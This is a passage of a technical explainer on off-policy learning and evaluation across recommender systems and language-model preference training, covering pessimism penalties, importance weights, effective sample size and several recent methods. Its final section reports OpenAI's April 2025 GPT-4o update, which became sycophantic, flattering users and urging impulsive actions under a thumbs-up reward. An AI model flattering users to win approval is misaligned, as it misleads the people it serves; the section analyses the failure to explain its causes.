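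The difference in what the guarantees cover is easier to reconcile, because a policy that falls short of $\pi^*$ by at most $\varepsilon$ in penalized reward falls short by at most $\varepsilon+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ in plain reward. If $\pi^*$ always chooses the safe output and $\beta=0.1$, the extra term is $0.1\times\log 2\approx0.07$. The DPO policy in the example still does poorly when scored by penalized reward, getting −0.23 compared with 0.30 for the reference policy.

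Other KL-based methods subtract an explicit uncertainty term, much as Jeunen and Goethals do. According to Huang and colleagues, Ye and colleagues (2024) obtained a single-policy guarantee for general policy classes this way, but a developer cannot compute their uncertainty term faithfully for a large language model. A KL penalty can therefore be part of a method with the stronger guarantee, but the pessimism comes from the uncertainty term. χPO avoids the blending assumption and is the better-supported choice when the reference model generated the response pairs. When another model generated them, χPO's theorem doesn't apply, and the lowered baseline is the more natural starting point if the responses have numerical scores.

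### The cost of pessimism

Too much caution makes the new system keep recommending the items the old one showed most. Suppose users of the invented shop clicked on the jacket in 20% of its 50 views and on the scarf in 30% of its 20 views. The standard errors are about 0.057 and 0.102. Subtracting $\alpha=2$ standard errors gives lower bounds of 0.087 for the jacket and 0.095 for the scarf, so the shop switches to the scarf. At $\alpha=3$, the bounds are 0.03 and −0.01, so it keeps the jacket.

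Too little caution brings the original problem back, even with a χ² penalty. In the four-output example with the wrong rewards, the learned policies earn these amounts:

| β | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| very large | 0.30 | 0.30 |

χPO works over a wider range of $\beta$, but at 0.01 it puts practically all its probability on the bad output. The limit on its ratios is then 101, and a ratio of 20 is enough to make a 5% output certain.

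The learner can't determine the best $\beta$ from the log. If neither rare output appears in it, the log looks the same whether the learner has picked the right rewards or the wrong ones. A $\beta$ close to zero is best if the rewards are right but leads to very poor results if they are wrong. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to select the ideal $\beta$ from data, because it depends on the unknown value and coverage of each policy. A default proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ doesn't require this knowledge, but the bound on the shortfall then grows with $C^{\pi^*}$ instead of its square root. For a comparison policy with a coefficient of 100, the bound is ten times as large.

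Repeated training on new logs can make excessive caution permanent. If the shop keeps showing the jacket because the scarf has too few views, the next log contains even fewer views of the scarf, too few to raise its lower bound.

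## Evaluating the new policy and deciding when to collect fresh data

Even a cautiously trained policy can be worse than the one it replaces, so both fields test new policies before release. A recommender team usually starts by estimating the policy's value from the log, which requires few resources and exposes no user to a bad system. If the estimate looks good, the team runs a live randomized test, randomly assigning users to the old or new system and comparing their clicks. Such tests need a lot of traffic. With a click rate of 0.50%, a team needs over 300,000 recommendations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 0.55%.

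A language-model developer can evaluate a new model without the log by sampling its responses to a fixed set of prompts. People or another model then compare these responses with the old model's. With 1,000 prompts, the measured win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a win rate of 55% is clearly better than even, but 52% may be due to chance.

### How many fresh rows a log is worth

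The *effective sample size*, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, is roughly the number of fresh outputs from the new policy that would give an estimate as precise as the log's. In a large log it is about $n/C^\pi$, because the coverage coefficient $C^\pi$ is also the average squared weight. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) calls the resulting connection between effective sample size and χ²-divergence well known.

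In the earlier two-response example, the logging policy gave the responses probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and the new policy gave each 0.5. The average squared weight was 25.3, so 1,000 logged rows are worth 1,000/25.3, or about 40 fresh ones. The log contains about 990 rows with the common response, each weighted 0.505, and about 10 with the rare one, each weighted 50, so those 10 rows make up about half of the total weight in the estimate.

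The effective sample size measured from a small log can be badly wrong. There is a 37% chance that 100 rows contain no rare response. Every weight is then 0.505, and because the weights are equal, the measured effective sample size is 100, the maximum. The problem is visible only in the average weight, which is about half what it should be.

### Why the calculation fails for long texts

Suppose a text has 500 positions. At each one, the logging policy chooses between two words with equal probability, and the new policy chooses the first word 60% of the time. The average squared weight is 1.04 per position, so for the whole text it is $1.04^{500}$, or about 330 million. By the formula, 1,000 logged texts are equivalent to about 0.000003 fresh ones. The measured effective sample size is never below 1, so it can't show this.

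The variance also overstates how much data an estimate needs. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that roughly $e^{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\mu)}$ samples are necessary and sufficient. In this example the KL divergence is 10.1, which gives about 24,000 texts, accurate only to within a factor of about 80. The number still grows exponentially with length, so doubling the text to 1,000 positions raises it to over 500 million. They also warn against using the sample variance to judge whether the estimate has converged.

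In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tested these estimates on real language models, using 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models. Llama 3.3 70B was the logging policy. The four policies to evaluate were a copy of the logging policy, the same model with a different system prompt, a larger Llama model, and a deliberately unhelpful one. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored every response, and the researchers treated these scores as the truth.

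For the three policies that differed from the logging policy, the effective sample size was below 1% of the log. Even for the copy of the logging policy it was 26%, although identical policies should give 100%. Landesberg and Narayan suspect that the recomputed probabilities didn't match those used in sampling, perhaps because the software split the text into tokens differently.

They then smoothed the weights using a cheaper judge's scores, which raised the effective sample size to between 82% and 99%. But the resulting estimates ordered only 47% of policy pairs correctly, slightly worse than chance. Generating new responses and scoring them with the cheaper judge, calibrated against some GPT-5 scores, ordered 94% correctly. Adding the logged data through a doubly robust estimator did not improve on this.

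The smoothing probably removed most of the information in the weights. An effective sample size of 95% means the weights have a standard deviation of only about 0.2, so the estimate for any policy is close to the plain average over the log.

Landesberg and Narayan instead blame poor coverage, which they measure as the share of logged responses that are typical of the new policy. A response counts as typical if its average log-probability per token is higher than that of the least likely tenth of the policy's own responses. The share was 80% for the copy and 19% to 49% for the others, and they advise against using logged data when the share is below 70%. That seems a sensible minimum, but poor coverage explains only part of the failure. By their formula, a share of 19% roughly doubles the standard error, but they report a 24-fold total increase for that policy. The rest comes from unequal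 weights within the covered region.

### Evaluating a model with old human rankings

*Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) examines whether people's rankings of one model's responses can be used to evaluate another model. In this setting, the logging policy selects and ranks a few responses from a list of candidates, and a person then reorders them. The reward is 1 if the policy and the person put the same response first, so a policy's value is the probability that its first choice is the person's favourite among the responses shown.

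This value is easy to interpret, but it measures how well a model orders its own candidates rather than how good they are. A model whose candidates are all poor can score well by putting the least bad one first. If a model drew two responses independently, the first would win half the time, regardless of the model's quality.

Bhargava and colleagues adapt the direct method, IPS and doubly robust estimation to this setting. Their direct method uses the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings. They also assume that a person's favourite depends on which responses appear but not on their order, which lets them compute weights for sets of responses instead of ordered lists.

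Suppose the logging policy gives three candidates, $a$, $b$ and $c$, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the new policy gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The log contains the list $(a,b)$, which has a probability of 0.3 under the old policy and 0.075 under the new one. Ordinary IPS counts this row as 0.25 if the person prefers $a$ and as 0 if they prefer $b$. The set $\{a,b\}$, in either order, has probabilities of 0.514 and 0.161, so its weight is 0.31. The set version multiplies this weight by the chance that the new policy would have put the preferred item first, which is 0.47 for $a$ and 0.53 for $b$. The row counts as 0.15 or 0.17, so the estimate varies much less.

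The published formula calculates that last chance as $\pi(a)/(\pi(a)+\pi(b))$, which gives 0.40 instead of 0.47. In general, the two values agree only if the list contains every candidate, so the estimator is biased for shorter lists despite the paper's proof that it is unbiased.

In simulations with seven candidates, the doubly robust version of the set estimator had the smallest absolute error when the reward model was correct. Ordinary IPS did worst when people ranked all seven candidates, since there are 5,040 possible orders. When the reward model was wrong, the direct method did worse than the IPS methods, and the doubly robust methods were less affected.

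A second test used 500 prompts from the Nectar dataset, each with seven responses from well-known models. The researchers treated Microsoft's Phi-3 as the logging policy and evaluated mixtures of Phi-3 and Llama 3. The set version of IPS had the smallest errors for lists longer than two, and ordinary IPS had the largest errors throughout. For pairs, the direct method did well, but the true values were so close to 50% that always guessing 50% would have worked too. Both models only choose among the seven given responses, so the test avoids the main difficulty with text. When a model writes its own responses, the weights again depend on the probabilities of entire texts.

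### Rankings that should not do worse than the old ones

Some ranking methods try to ensure during training that a new policy is safe to release, which for Gupta means that it performs at least as well as the production system. The approach in Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2023), in *Safe Deployment for Counterfactual Learning to Rank with Exposure-Based Risk Minimization*, resembles CRM but compares how much *exposure* two policies give each item. An item's exposure $\rho(d)$ is the probability that a user looks at it. Let $\rho'$ be the exposures divided by their total, $Z$, and let $\rho_0'$ be the same quantity under the logging policy. The average squared exposure weight is

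$$d_2=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_d\frac{\rho'(d)^2}{\rho_0'(d)}\right],$$

and with probability at least $1-\delta$ the expected number of clicks satisfies

$$V(\pi)\;\ge\;\hat V_{\mathrm{IPS}}(\pi)-\sqrt{\frac ZN\cdot\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\,d_2},$$

where $N$ is the number of logged rankings. The method maximizes the right-hand side.

Suppose the invented shop lists the jacket first, then the boots, then the scarf, and users look at these positions with probabilities of 1, 1/4 and 1/9. With 1,000 rows and 95% confidence, the penalty is 0.16 clicks per visit for keeping this order, 0.17 for swapping the boots and the scarf, and 0.42 for reversing the list. Weights for entire lists can't distinguish the swap from the reversal, because neither new list appears in the log.

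The researchers simulated clicks on three public search datasets. Their logging policy came from a system trained on 3% of the human relevance judgments. These are the results on the Istella dataset, measured by NDCG, a score between 0 and 1 that rewards putting relevant documents near the top:

| Method | 400 rows | 40 million rows | 1 billion rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| logging policy | 0.635 | 0.635 | 0.635 |
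| CRM on whole lists | 0.449 | 0.668 | 0.672 |
| exposure IPS, no penalty | 0.576 | 0.696 | 0.706 |
| exposure IPS with penalty | 0.635 | 0.695 | 0.706 |

With the penalty, the new policy matched the old one after about 400 rows, compared with 11,000 without it. On the other two datasets, it needed about 125 and 350 rows instead of 1,100 and 10,000. The penalty shrinks as the log grows, so it hardly affects the final result.

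The theorem's guarantee is weaker than "never worse" because it applies to one policy chosen in advance, while training searches for the policy with the highest bound. It also assumes that clicks depend only on an item's relevance and position.

*Practical and Robust Safety Guarantees for Advanced Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2024) drops the assumption about clicks. Its method, *proximal ranking policy optimization* (PRPO), adapts PPO's clipping to ranking by clipping the ratio of an item's new exposure to its old exposure. Raising a promising item's ratio above an upper limit, or reducing a poor item's ratio below a lower limit, does not improve the objective further. With a limit of 15% and standard NDCG position weights, moving an item from eighth place to sixth raises its weight by 13%, and the whole increase counts toward the objective. Moving it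 to fifth would raise its weight by 23%, but only 15% would count.

For any tolerated change in performance, some choice of limits provably keeps the best policy under this objective within that tolerance, however users behave. This guarantee also caps the possible gains. For instance, if both limits are 1, the new ranking is the same as the old one.

To test this, they simulated users who tended to click on irrelevant documents and avoid relevant ones. With fixed limits, PRPO's largest losses on the three datasets were about 12%, 10% and 20%. A doubly robust version of their earlier method failed badly because its penalty shrank as misleading clicks accumulated. According to *Proximal Ranking Policy Optimization for Practical Safety in Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (2024), a shorter paper on the method, PRPO's losses levelled off after about a million interactions.

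With ordinary simulated clicks, PRPO matched the logging policy's performance within about 500 queries and eventually matched that of unrestricted doubly robust learning. But in those runs, the limits on changes to an item's exposure loosened as the log grew. At a million rows, exposure could change by a factor of 10,000 before clipping applied, which is practically no protection. A team therefore has to choose between lasting protection and the full gain from more data.

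### Offline and online preference training

Online preference training collects new comparisons as the model changes. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes most existing systems as offline, meaning that they collect comparisons once, from fixed policies. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tang and colleagues had already found a clear advantage for online methods in 2024.

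Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured the size of this advantage. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts, with one comparison per prompt. Their offline method collects all comparisons on the starting model's responses, fits a reward model to them, and trains the policy. The periodic method collects comparisons on the latest model's responses and retrains after every 25,600 comparisons, so it needs only about eight rounds. The online method updates the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons.

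A fourth method also chooses which responses to compare. It generates 16 responses to each prompt and scores them with 100 small reward networks that share most of their parameters. It then collects a judgment on the pair for which the networks' predictions of the winner vary most. For one prompt to classify a comment as positive or negative, it would compare "positive" with "Neutral" rather than two versions of "positive".

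All three alternatives did much better than offline training. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the fourth method matched offline training with 200,000. The researchers predict a 1,000-fold advantage at a million comparisons, but that prediction depends on extending the offline curve to a billion comparisons, 5,000 times as many as they used. The judgments came from a larger model trained on human feedback, so the experiment doesn't show how much the methods would gain with human annotators, who may be less consistent.

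The online method's update multiplies $\nabla\log\pi(y)$ by the predicted probability that $y$ wins, minus one half. Performance eventually collapsed unless the researchers added a small positive constant to this factor, which is equivalent to lowering the baseline, as in asymmetric REINFORCE. The constant matters even though the responses are fresh, because the method trains largely on the best and worst of 16 responses rather than on a random sample.

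Choosing uncertain responses is the opposite of pessimism and resembles the uncertainty bonus in Yahoo's news recommender. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) adds a bonus for responses in regions that earlier comparisons cover poorly. Zhang argues that without this bonus, limited data can lead a model to abandon those regions before anyone finds out whether they contain good responses.

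### Fresh responses and fresh judgments

The offline method of Asghari and colleagues trains on fresh responses, but its reward model learned only from comparisons of the starting model's responses. The 10-fold difference therefore comes largely from fresh comparisons, although the online methods also use a different update. Fresh comparisons are not enough by themselves. Updating the policy directly from them, without a reward model, worked only somewhat better than offline training.

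New responses scored by an old reward model add no information about what people want, and the old model may misjudge them. In Landesberg and Narayan's experiment, the cheap judge overrated the unhelpful policy by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, even after calibration on the logging policy's responses. In a separate test on programming tasks, GPT-4o mini overrated its own answers by 0.065.

They recommend comparing the judge's scores with those from the standard the developer trusts most, on 50 to 200 new responses from each policy. If the differences between the two scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, 100 responses give a standard error of 0.02 for their mean difference. An average judge error of 0.31 would then be obvious, but one of 0.02 could go unnoticed.

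Fresh judgments matter much less when a program can check the answers. In Ritter and colleagues' programming experiment, models generated solutions only twice. The starting model wrote eight for each problem, and after one pass of training, the new model wrote another set for 4,000 of the problems. The rewards came from testing the code, so there was no reward model to become outdated.

### When to stop offline training

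The most direct reason to stop training is that the win rate on newly generated responses has peaked. Asghari and colleagues save their offline model every 160 updates and keep the version with the highest win rate on 1,000 prompts. They then measure its performance on 1,000 different prompts, which avoids the optimizer's curse.

Overoptimization and a reward model that fails a check on new responses are also reasons to stop. In either case, the developer should return to the best saved version and spend the remaining budget on judgments of that version's responses. If the win rate is still rising and the reward model passes the check, the developer can wait to collect more data.

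A recommender team should stop relying on its log when the average weight is far from 1 or the effective sample size is too small to distinguish the new policy from the old one. If the lower bound on the new policy's value is above the old policy's value, the next step is a live test. If only the estimate is higher, the team needs more data on the items that the new policy tends to recommend.

A small share of fresh data can be enough. Suppose the new policy in the two-response example produces 10% of the next 1,000 rows. The rare response's probability in the log rises from 1% to 5.9%, the average squared weight falls from 25.3 to 4.5, and the effective sample size rises from about 40 to 222. No weight can exceed 10, because every output is at least a tenth as likely in the log as under the new policy. This limit holds even for long texts. But if the two models write very differently, nearly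 all the information comes from the 100 fresh responses.

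## Training a language model on logged user feedback

A deployed language model that stores its replies and its users' reactions produces the same kind of log as a shop's recommender system. Each row holds a context, an output, a reaction such as a click or a thumbs-up and, if the developer records it, the propensity. Recommender methods apply directly to this log, but their success still depends on how many outputs the policy chooses among. Researchers have tried them with policies that generate whole texts, choose among a thousand prompts, or choose among about ten answers.

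### Single rated texts

*Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) introduces causal preference optimization (CPO), which trains a language model on texts that each have one numerical rating. Such datasets are far more common than preference pairs. CPO treats the language model as the target policy and maximizes the IPS estimate.

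They call the problem causal because readers usually choose what they read. People who enjoy hateful comments read more of them and rate them more highly, so a model trained on the raw ratings may learn that hateful comments are good. Randomly assigning texts to readers removes this effect and makes the propensities known. With 1,000 texts and uniform assignment, each propensity is 0.001.

Knowing the propensities doesn't fix missing support, however, because a language model can write countless texts outside the collection, all with a propensity of zero. Lin and colleagues expect this to matter little in practice. In their experiments, they replaced the known propensities with probabilities from a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on the collection. These probabilities are positive for every text, but at best they estimate a wider distribution that the texts came from, so the proof that CPO is unbiased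 no longer applies.

A doubly robust version of CPO adds a model that predicts ratings, and developers can train this model on larger, non-randomized data. With GPT-4 as the judge, this version beat both ordinary fine-tuning and the rating model alone at making comments less hateful. On texts about the Hong Kong protests, where ratings were hard to predict, plain CPO did best. When the researchers trained the rating model on ratings with the sign reversed, optimizing against that model alone gave significantly worse texts, but the doubly robust version did not degrade. The judgments were noisy, though. Human annotators agreed with one another at 0.17 and with GPT-4 at 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

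### Choosing among a thousand prompts

*Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses logged feedback to learn which prompt to give a language model, without changing the model. For example, a film site might ask a model to describe a film, add "thriller" or "romance" to the prompt depending on the user, and log the word, the description and whether the user clicked. Because the model stays the same, the method works even with a closed model and doesn't disturb its safety training.

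It also removes the product of token ratios. Let $a$ be the prompt and $s$ the text that the frozen model writes. The probability of $s$ given $a$ is the same under both policies, so it cancels:

$$\frac{\pi(a\mid x)\,p(s\mid x,a)}{\mu(a\mid x)\,p(s\mid x,a)}=\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\mu(a\mid x)}$$

The prompt corresponds to the recommended item, but even this single ratio causes problems when there are many prompts. Suppose the site chose its prompt uniformly from 1,000 words and the new policy always uses "thriller". A log of 8,000 rows contains about eight with that word, each with a weight of 1,000. Clicks on descriptions written for "suspense" get a weight of zero, even if the two words produce almost identical descriptions.

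The proposed method, direct sentence off-policy gradient (DSO), uses this similarity. It weights each row by how often the two policies produce a text *close to* the logged one:

$$w(s)=\frac{\pi(\phi(s)\mid x)}{\mu(\phi(s)\mid x)},\qquad \pi(\phi(s)\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\pi}\big[K(s,s')\big].$$

The kernel $K$ is large when two texts have similar embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing their meaning. If ten of the 1,000 words lead to descriptions that the kernel treats as the same, those descriptions make up 1% of the log, so their weight is 100. About 80 rows then contribute instead of eight, and the average squared weight falls from 1,000 to 100.

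During training, the program draws a prompt from the current policy, has the frozen model write a new text, and compares it with the logged one. The closer the match, the more of the logged reward the new prompt receives:

$$w(s)\,\nabla\log\pi(\phi(s)\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi,\;s'\sim p(\cdot\mid x,a)}\left[\frac{K(s,s')\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid x)}{\mu(\phi(s)\mid x)}\right]$$

The denominator depends only on the old policy, so a network can learn it once, before policy training starts. A learned denominator also tends to be less extreme than an exact one. The network's loss hardly changes if it predicts 0.0001 instead of the true 0.00001, but the weight becomes ten times smaller.

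This sharing of rewards adds bias. Suppose users click on 20% of the "thriller" descriptions and on 10% of those for the other nine words. The group average is 11%, and if the kernel can't separate the descriptions, the policy can't learn that "thriller" is better. The main term in the bias theorem of Kiyohara and colleagues measures this bias as the difference between the rewards that the old and new policies earn within a neighbourhood of similar texts. A narrower kernel reduces the bias but makes the weights large again.

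In a simulation with 1,000 prompts, DSO learned a better policy from 500 rows than IPS, the direct method and doubly robust estimation did from 8,000. The simulation let different prompts produce similar texts, which suits DSO. In a more realistic test, the language model Mistral-7B wrote film descriptions with an extra word chosen from 1,000 options, and the log had 50,000 rows. DSO's average improvement over descriptions written without an extra word was about five times that of the other methods. But the reactions came from a network trained on film ratings, and people's opinion of a film is different from their reaction to its description.

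### Choosing among a few answers

When there are only a few options and one of them is right, a much simpler method works. *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (Yuan, 2026) studies a small language model that reads a message and a list of options and gives each option a probability. A bank could use such a *decision head* to sort customers' questions into categories. The bank's log would show whether the chosen category was right, but it wouldn't show the right category when the choice was wrong.

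A common practice is to fine-tune on the successes and throw the failures away. Yuan's method, Chosen-Action Proper Scoring (CAPS), keeps both and minimizes

$$\big(r-\pi(a\mid x)\big)^2,$$

where $a$ is the chosen option and $r$ is 1 if it was right and 0 if not. If the model gave the option 70%, the loss is 0.09 after a success and 0.49 after a failure. This is the direct method, with the model's own probability as the predicted reward.

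The main test used customer messages to a bank, with ten options for each message. The starting model produced the log, choosing at random a tenth of the time, and was right in 74% of rows. The second test was to identify the emotion in a message from six options, and the starting model was right in 47% of rows. The table shows results after training on 5,000 rows. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

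| Training | Bank: accuracy | Bank: calibration error | Emotion: accuracy | Emotion: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 85.1% | 0.063 | 54.0% | 0.251 |
| successes only | 90.5% | 0.078 | 61.5% | 0.256 |
| CAPS | 93.1% | 0.025 | 82.7% | 0.046 |
| all correct labels | 94.6% | 0.022 | 87.1% | 0.041 |

Keeping the failures matters most when there are many of them. It also makes confident answers more reliable. Among bank messages where the model's confidence was at least 95%, CAPS was right 98.6% of the time, compared with 94.2% for training only on successes. CAPS reached that confidence on fewer messages, however, and the successes-only figures come from a single training run.

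Propensity weights made no measurable difference. For any message and option, the squared error is smallest when the model's probability equals the true chance that the option is right, regardless of how often the old model chose that option. If the model can't fit every option, the weights affect which errors it makes, but otherwise they have no effect. In the prompt simulation, by contrast, rewards were noisy and the direct method did badly with many prompts. Yuan did not test POEM, BanditNet or doubly robust learning.

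The score works as a loss but not as a reward for the sampled option. In an earlier run, Yuan used it as a REINFORCE reward, and accuracy on questions with ordered answers fell from 63.6% to 11.1%. A wrong option with a probability of 5% has a squared error of 0.0025, while the right option at 60% has an error of 0.16, so the update rewards the wrong option more.

Yuan derived the feedback from known labels, so it was cleaner than real feedback would be. When a fraction $f$ of the outcomes was flipped at random, the model's confidence moved towards $f+(1-2f)p$, where $p$ is the true chance of being right. A developer who knows $f$ can use this formula to estimate $p$. At $f=0.2$, a stated confidence of 74% becomes (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6, or 90%. Long training on noisy feedback was harmful. At $f=0.3$, accuracy ended at 73.4%, below the starting model's. Stopping training when the model best fit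 held-out logged outcomes avoided this drop.

### Softmax DPO for recommenders

Methods have also moved from language models to recommenders. Some recommenders are now language models that read a list of films a user has watched and write the title of the next one. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, adapt DPO to this task by contrasting the chosen item $y_w$ with several others at once. With the implicit reward $\hat r=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, the loss is

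$$-\log\frac{e^{\hat r(x,y_w)}}{e^{\hat r(x,y_w)}+\sum_l e^{\hat r(x,y_l)}}.$$

With one negative item, this loss is ordinary DPO. If the reference model is also uniform, it has the same form as Bayesian personalized ranking, a loss that recommender researchers had been using since 2009, years before DPO.

When there are several negatives, the loss pushes down hardest on those with the highest implicit rewards under the current model. If three negatives have implicit rewards of 1, 0 and 0, the first receives 58% of the downward push and the others 21% each.

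The model picked the right next item from a list of candidates 66% of the time for books, 66% for music and 53% for films, compared with 53%, 45% and 47% for the best earlier language-model recommender. The extra negatives explain only part of this lead, since DPO with one negative reached 64%, 63% and 49% in a separate comparison.

Accuracy on the music data kept rising up to 15 negatives, the most that Chen and colleagues tried. *DynamicPO* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a related loss that averages over the negatives and found that accuracy fell beyond a certain number of them, even though the training loss kept improving. Most negatives were already easy to tell from the chosen item, and they dominated the average. Meanwhile, the share of negatives that the model scored at least as high as the chosen item rose from 6.3% to 7.6%. To fix this, *DynamicPO* trains on the highest-scoring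 negatives.

Zhu, Steck and colleagues (2026), in *Mult-DPO*, extend the loss to users who chose several items. An exact version has to consider every order in which the user might have ranked the chosen items, and ten items have over 3.6 million orders. Their loss avoids this by treating the chosen items as independent draws:

$$-\sum_{w=1}^{k}\hat r(x,y_w)+k\log\sum_{y}e^{\hat r(x,y)}$$

The second sum covers all the chosen and negative items. The paper proves that this loss is an upper bound on the exact loss, up to a constant, and it reduces to softmax DPO when there is only one chosen item.

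### Whether a missing click is a rejection

In a preference pair, an annotator has read both responses. The negatives in softmax DPO are random items that the user didn't choose, and the user may never have seen them. Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues (2019), in *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback*, model a click as requiring both exposure and interest:

$$P(\text{click})=P(\text{seen})\times P(\text{interested})$$

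Suppose the invented shop shows the scarf to a random 20% of users and the jacket to a random 50%. If 30% of users would click on the scarf when shown it and 20% would click on the jacket, the log has scarf clicks from 6% of users and jacket clicks from 10%. Of the 94% who didn't click on the scarf, about a quarter would have done so if they had seen it. Counting everyone who didn't click on an item as having rejected it therefore makes the jacket look more popular than the scarf.

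Dividing by the propensity, which here is the probability that a user saw the item, corrects this and gives 6%/0.2 = 30% and 10%/0.5 = 20%. Saito and colleagues build a loss on this idea and limit the largest weights. Their method improved recommendations most for rare items. However, click logs often don't contain the propensity.

DPO with random negatives makes the error worse. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) show in *SPRec* that its optimum has the same form that Pan and colleagues found for preference pairs labeled by source. Before normalization, training multiplies an item's reference probability by $(p/q)^{1/\beta}$, where $p$ is now the item's share of the logged choices and $q$ is its share of the negatives. In the shop, the jacket gets five clicks for every three on the scarf, and a reference model trained on those clicks recommends them in the same ratio. With uniform negatives,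 DPO raises the odds of showing the jacket rather than the scarf to 2.8 to 1 at $\beta=1$ and to about 276 to 1 at $\beta=0.1$, although more users would like the scarf. In an experiment by Gao and colleagues with 100 items and no user histories, DPO concentrated nearly all recommendations on the most popular fifth of the items.

Their solution is to use the model's own recommendations as negatives, so that training does more to lower the probability of items the model shows too often. In the shop, at $\beta=1$, this brings the odds back to 5 to 3. It stops the amplification, but it can't show that the scarf is better, which requires exposure probabilities.

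Using negatives that the model already rates highly is risky because they include the unseen items the user is most likely to enjoy. In *Aligning Multimodal Sequential Recommendations via Robust Direct Preference Optimization with Sparse MoE*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that always using the top-rated unchosen item was only slightly better than picking one at random. Drawing at random from the model's top 50 worked best. They attribute this advantage to fewer false rejections, which is plausible, but the greater variety of training pairs may also have helped.

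Standard offline tests count a recommendation as wrong whenever it differs from the item the user chose next. An item the user would have liked but never saw is therefore treated as an error in testing, just as it is in training. Explicit rejections are better evidence of dislike, but they are scarce. *Shape Your Feed* (2026) describes a system that trains with DPO on users' explicit feedback and uses language models to judge items that have none. Those judgments are predictions, with the same weaknesses as any reward model's.

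### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A chatbot's user normally sees the reply, so exposure is less of a problem, but the user's reaction may measure the wrong thing. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

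The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably made the problem worse because they can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

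To see what off-policy methods could have done, let $V_r$ be a policy's average rating and $V_u$ its average benefit to users. The error in an estimate from the log has two parts:

$$\hat V_r(\pi)-V_u(\pi)=\underbrace{\hat V_r(\pi)-V_r(\pi)}_{\text{estimation error}}+\underbrace{V_r(\pi)-V_u(\pi)}_{\text{wrong reward}}$$

Suppose 60% of users give a thumbs-up to a candid reply and 80% to a flattering one, but on a scale from 0 to 1, the candid reply is worth 0.7 to them and the flattering one 0.4. With correct propensities, IPS estimates the rating of a policy that always flatters at 0.8, and a longer log makes that estimate more precise. The second part of the error stays at 0.4 because it doesn't depend on the log or its weights.

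The GPT-4o failure seems to belong mainly to this second kind. According to OpenAI, the model generates new responses during reinforcement learning, and reward signals are used to score them. The responses come from roughly the current policy, so importance weights would be close to 1 and have little effect. OpenAI doesn't explain how it turned the ratings into a reward. If it trained a reward model on ratings of older replies, that model may also have scored the new ones inaccurately.

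The live test is stronger evidence. Before the release, a small number of users tried the new model, and their reactions looked positive. They were reacting to the new policy's own replies, and off-policy estimation tries to predict such reactions from a log, so even a perfect estimate would have supported the release. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and went ahead because users seemed to like the model.

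Propensities can also correct for the fact that not everyone leaves a rating. Suppose 60% of users are pleased, and 10% of pleased users leave a rating but only 5% of the others do. Then 75% of the ratings are positive. The developer can recover the 60% figure by weighting each rating by the inverse of the probability that such a user leaves one, but would have to estimate those probabilities some other way, such as by surveying random users. Even the corrected figure measures only how many users were pleased, and a pleased user may not have been well served.

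The correction for random noise in Yuan's experiments doesn't help either. If every outcome has the same chance of being flipped, better options still get better feedback on average. But undeserved praise for flattery can give the worse option better feedback, as in the example with the candid and flattering replies. A KL penalty can limit how far the model moves towards flattery, but it also restricts useful changes.

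OpenAI planned to add sycophancy tests, treat behavioural problems as reasons to block a release, and give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Relying on long-term satisfaction makes off-policy estimation more important again, because if a developer waits a month to learn whether users are still satisfied, a newer model may already have replaced the one that wrote the replies.
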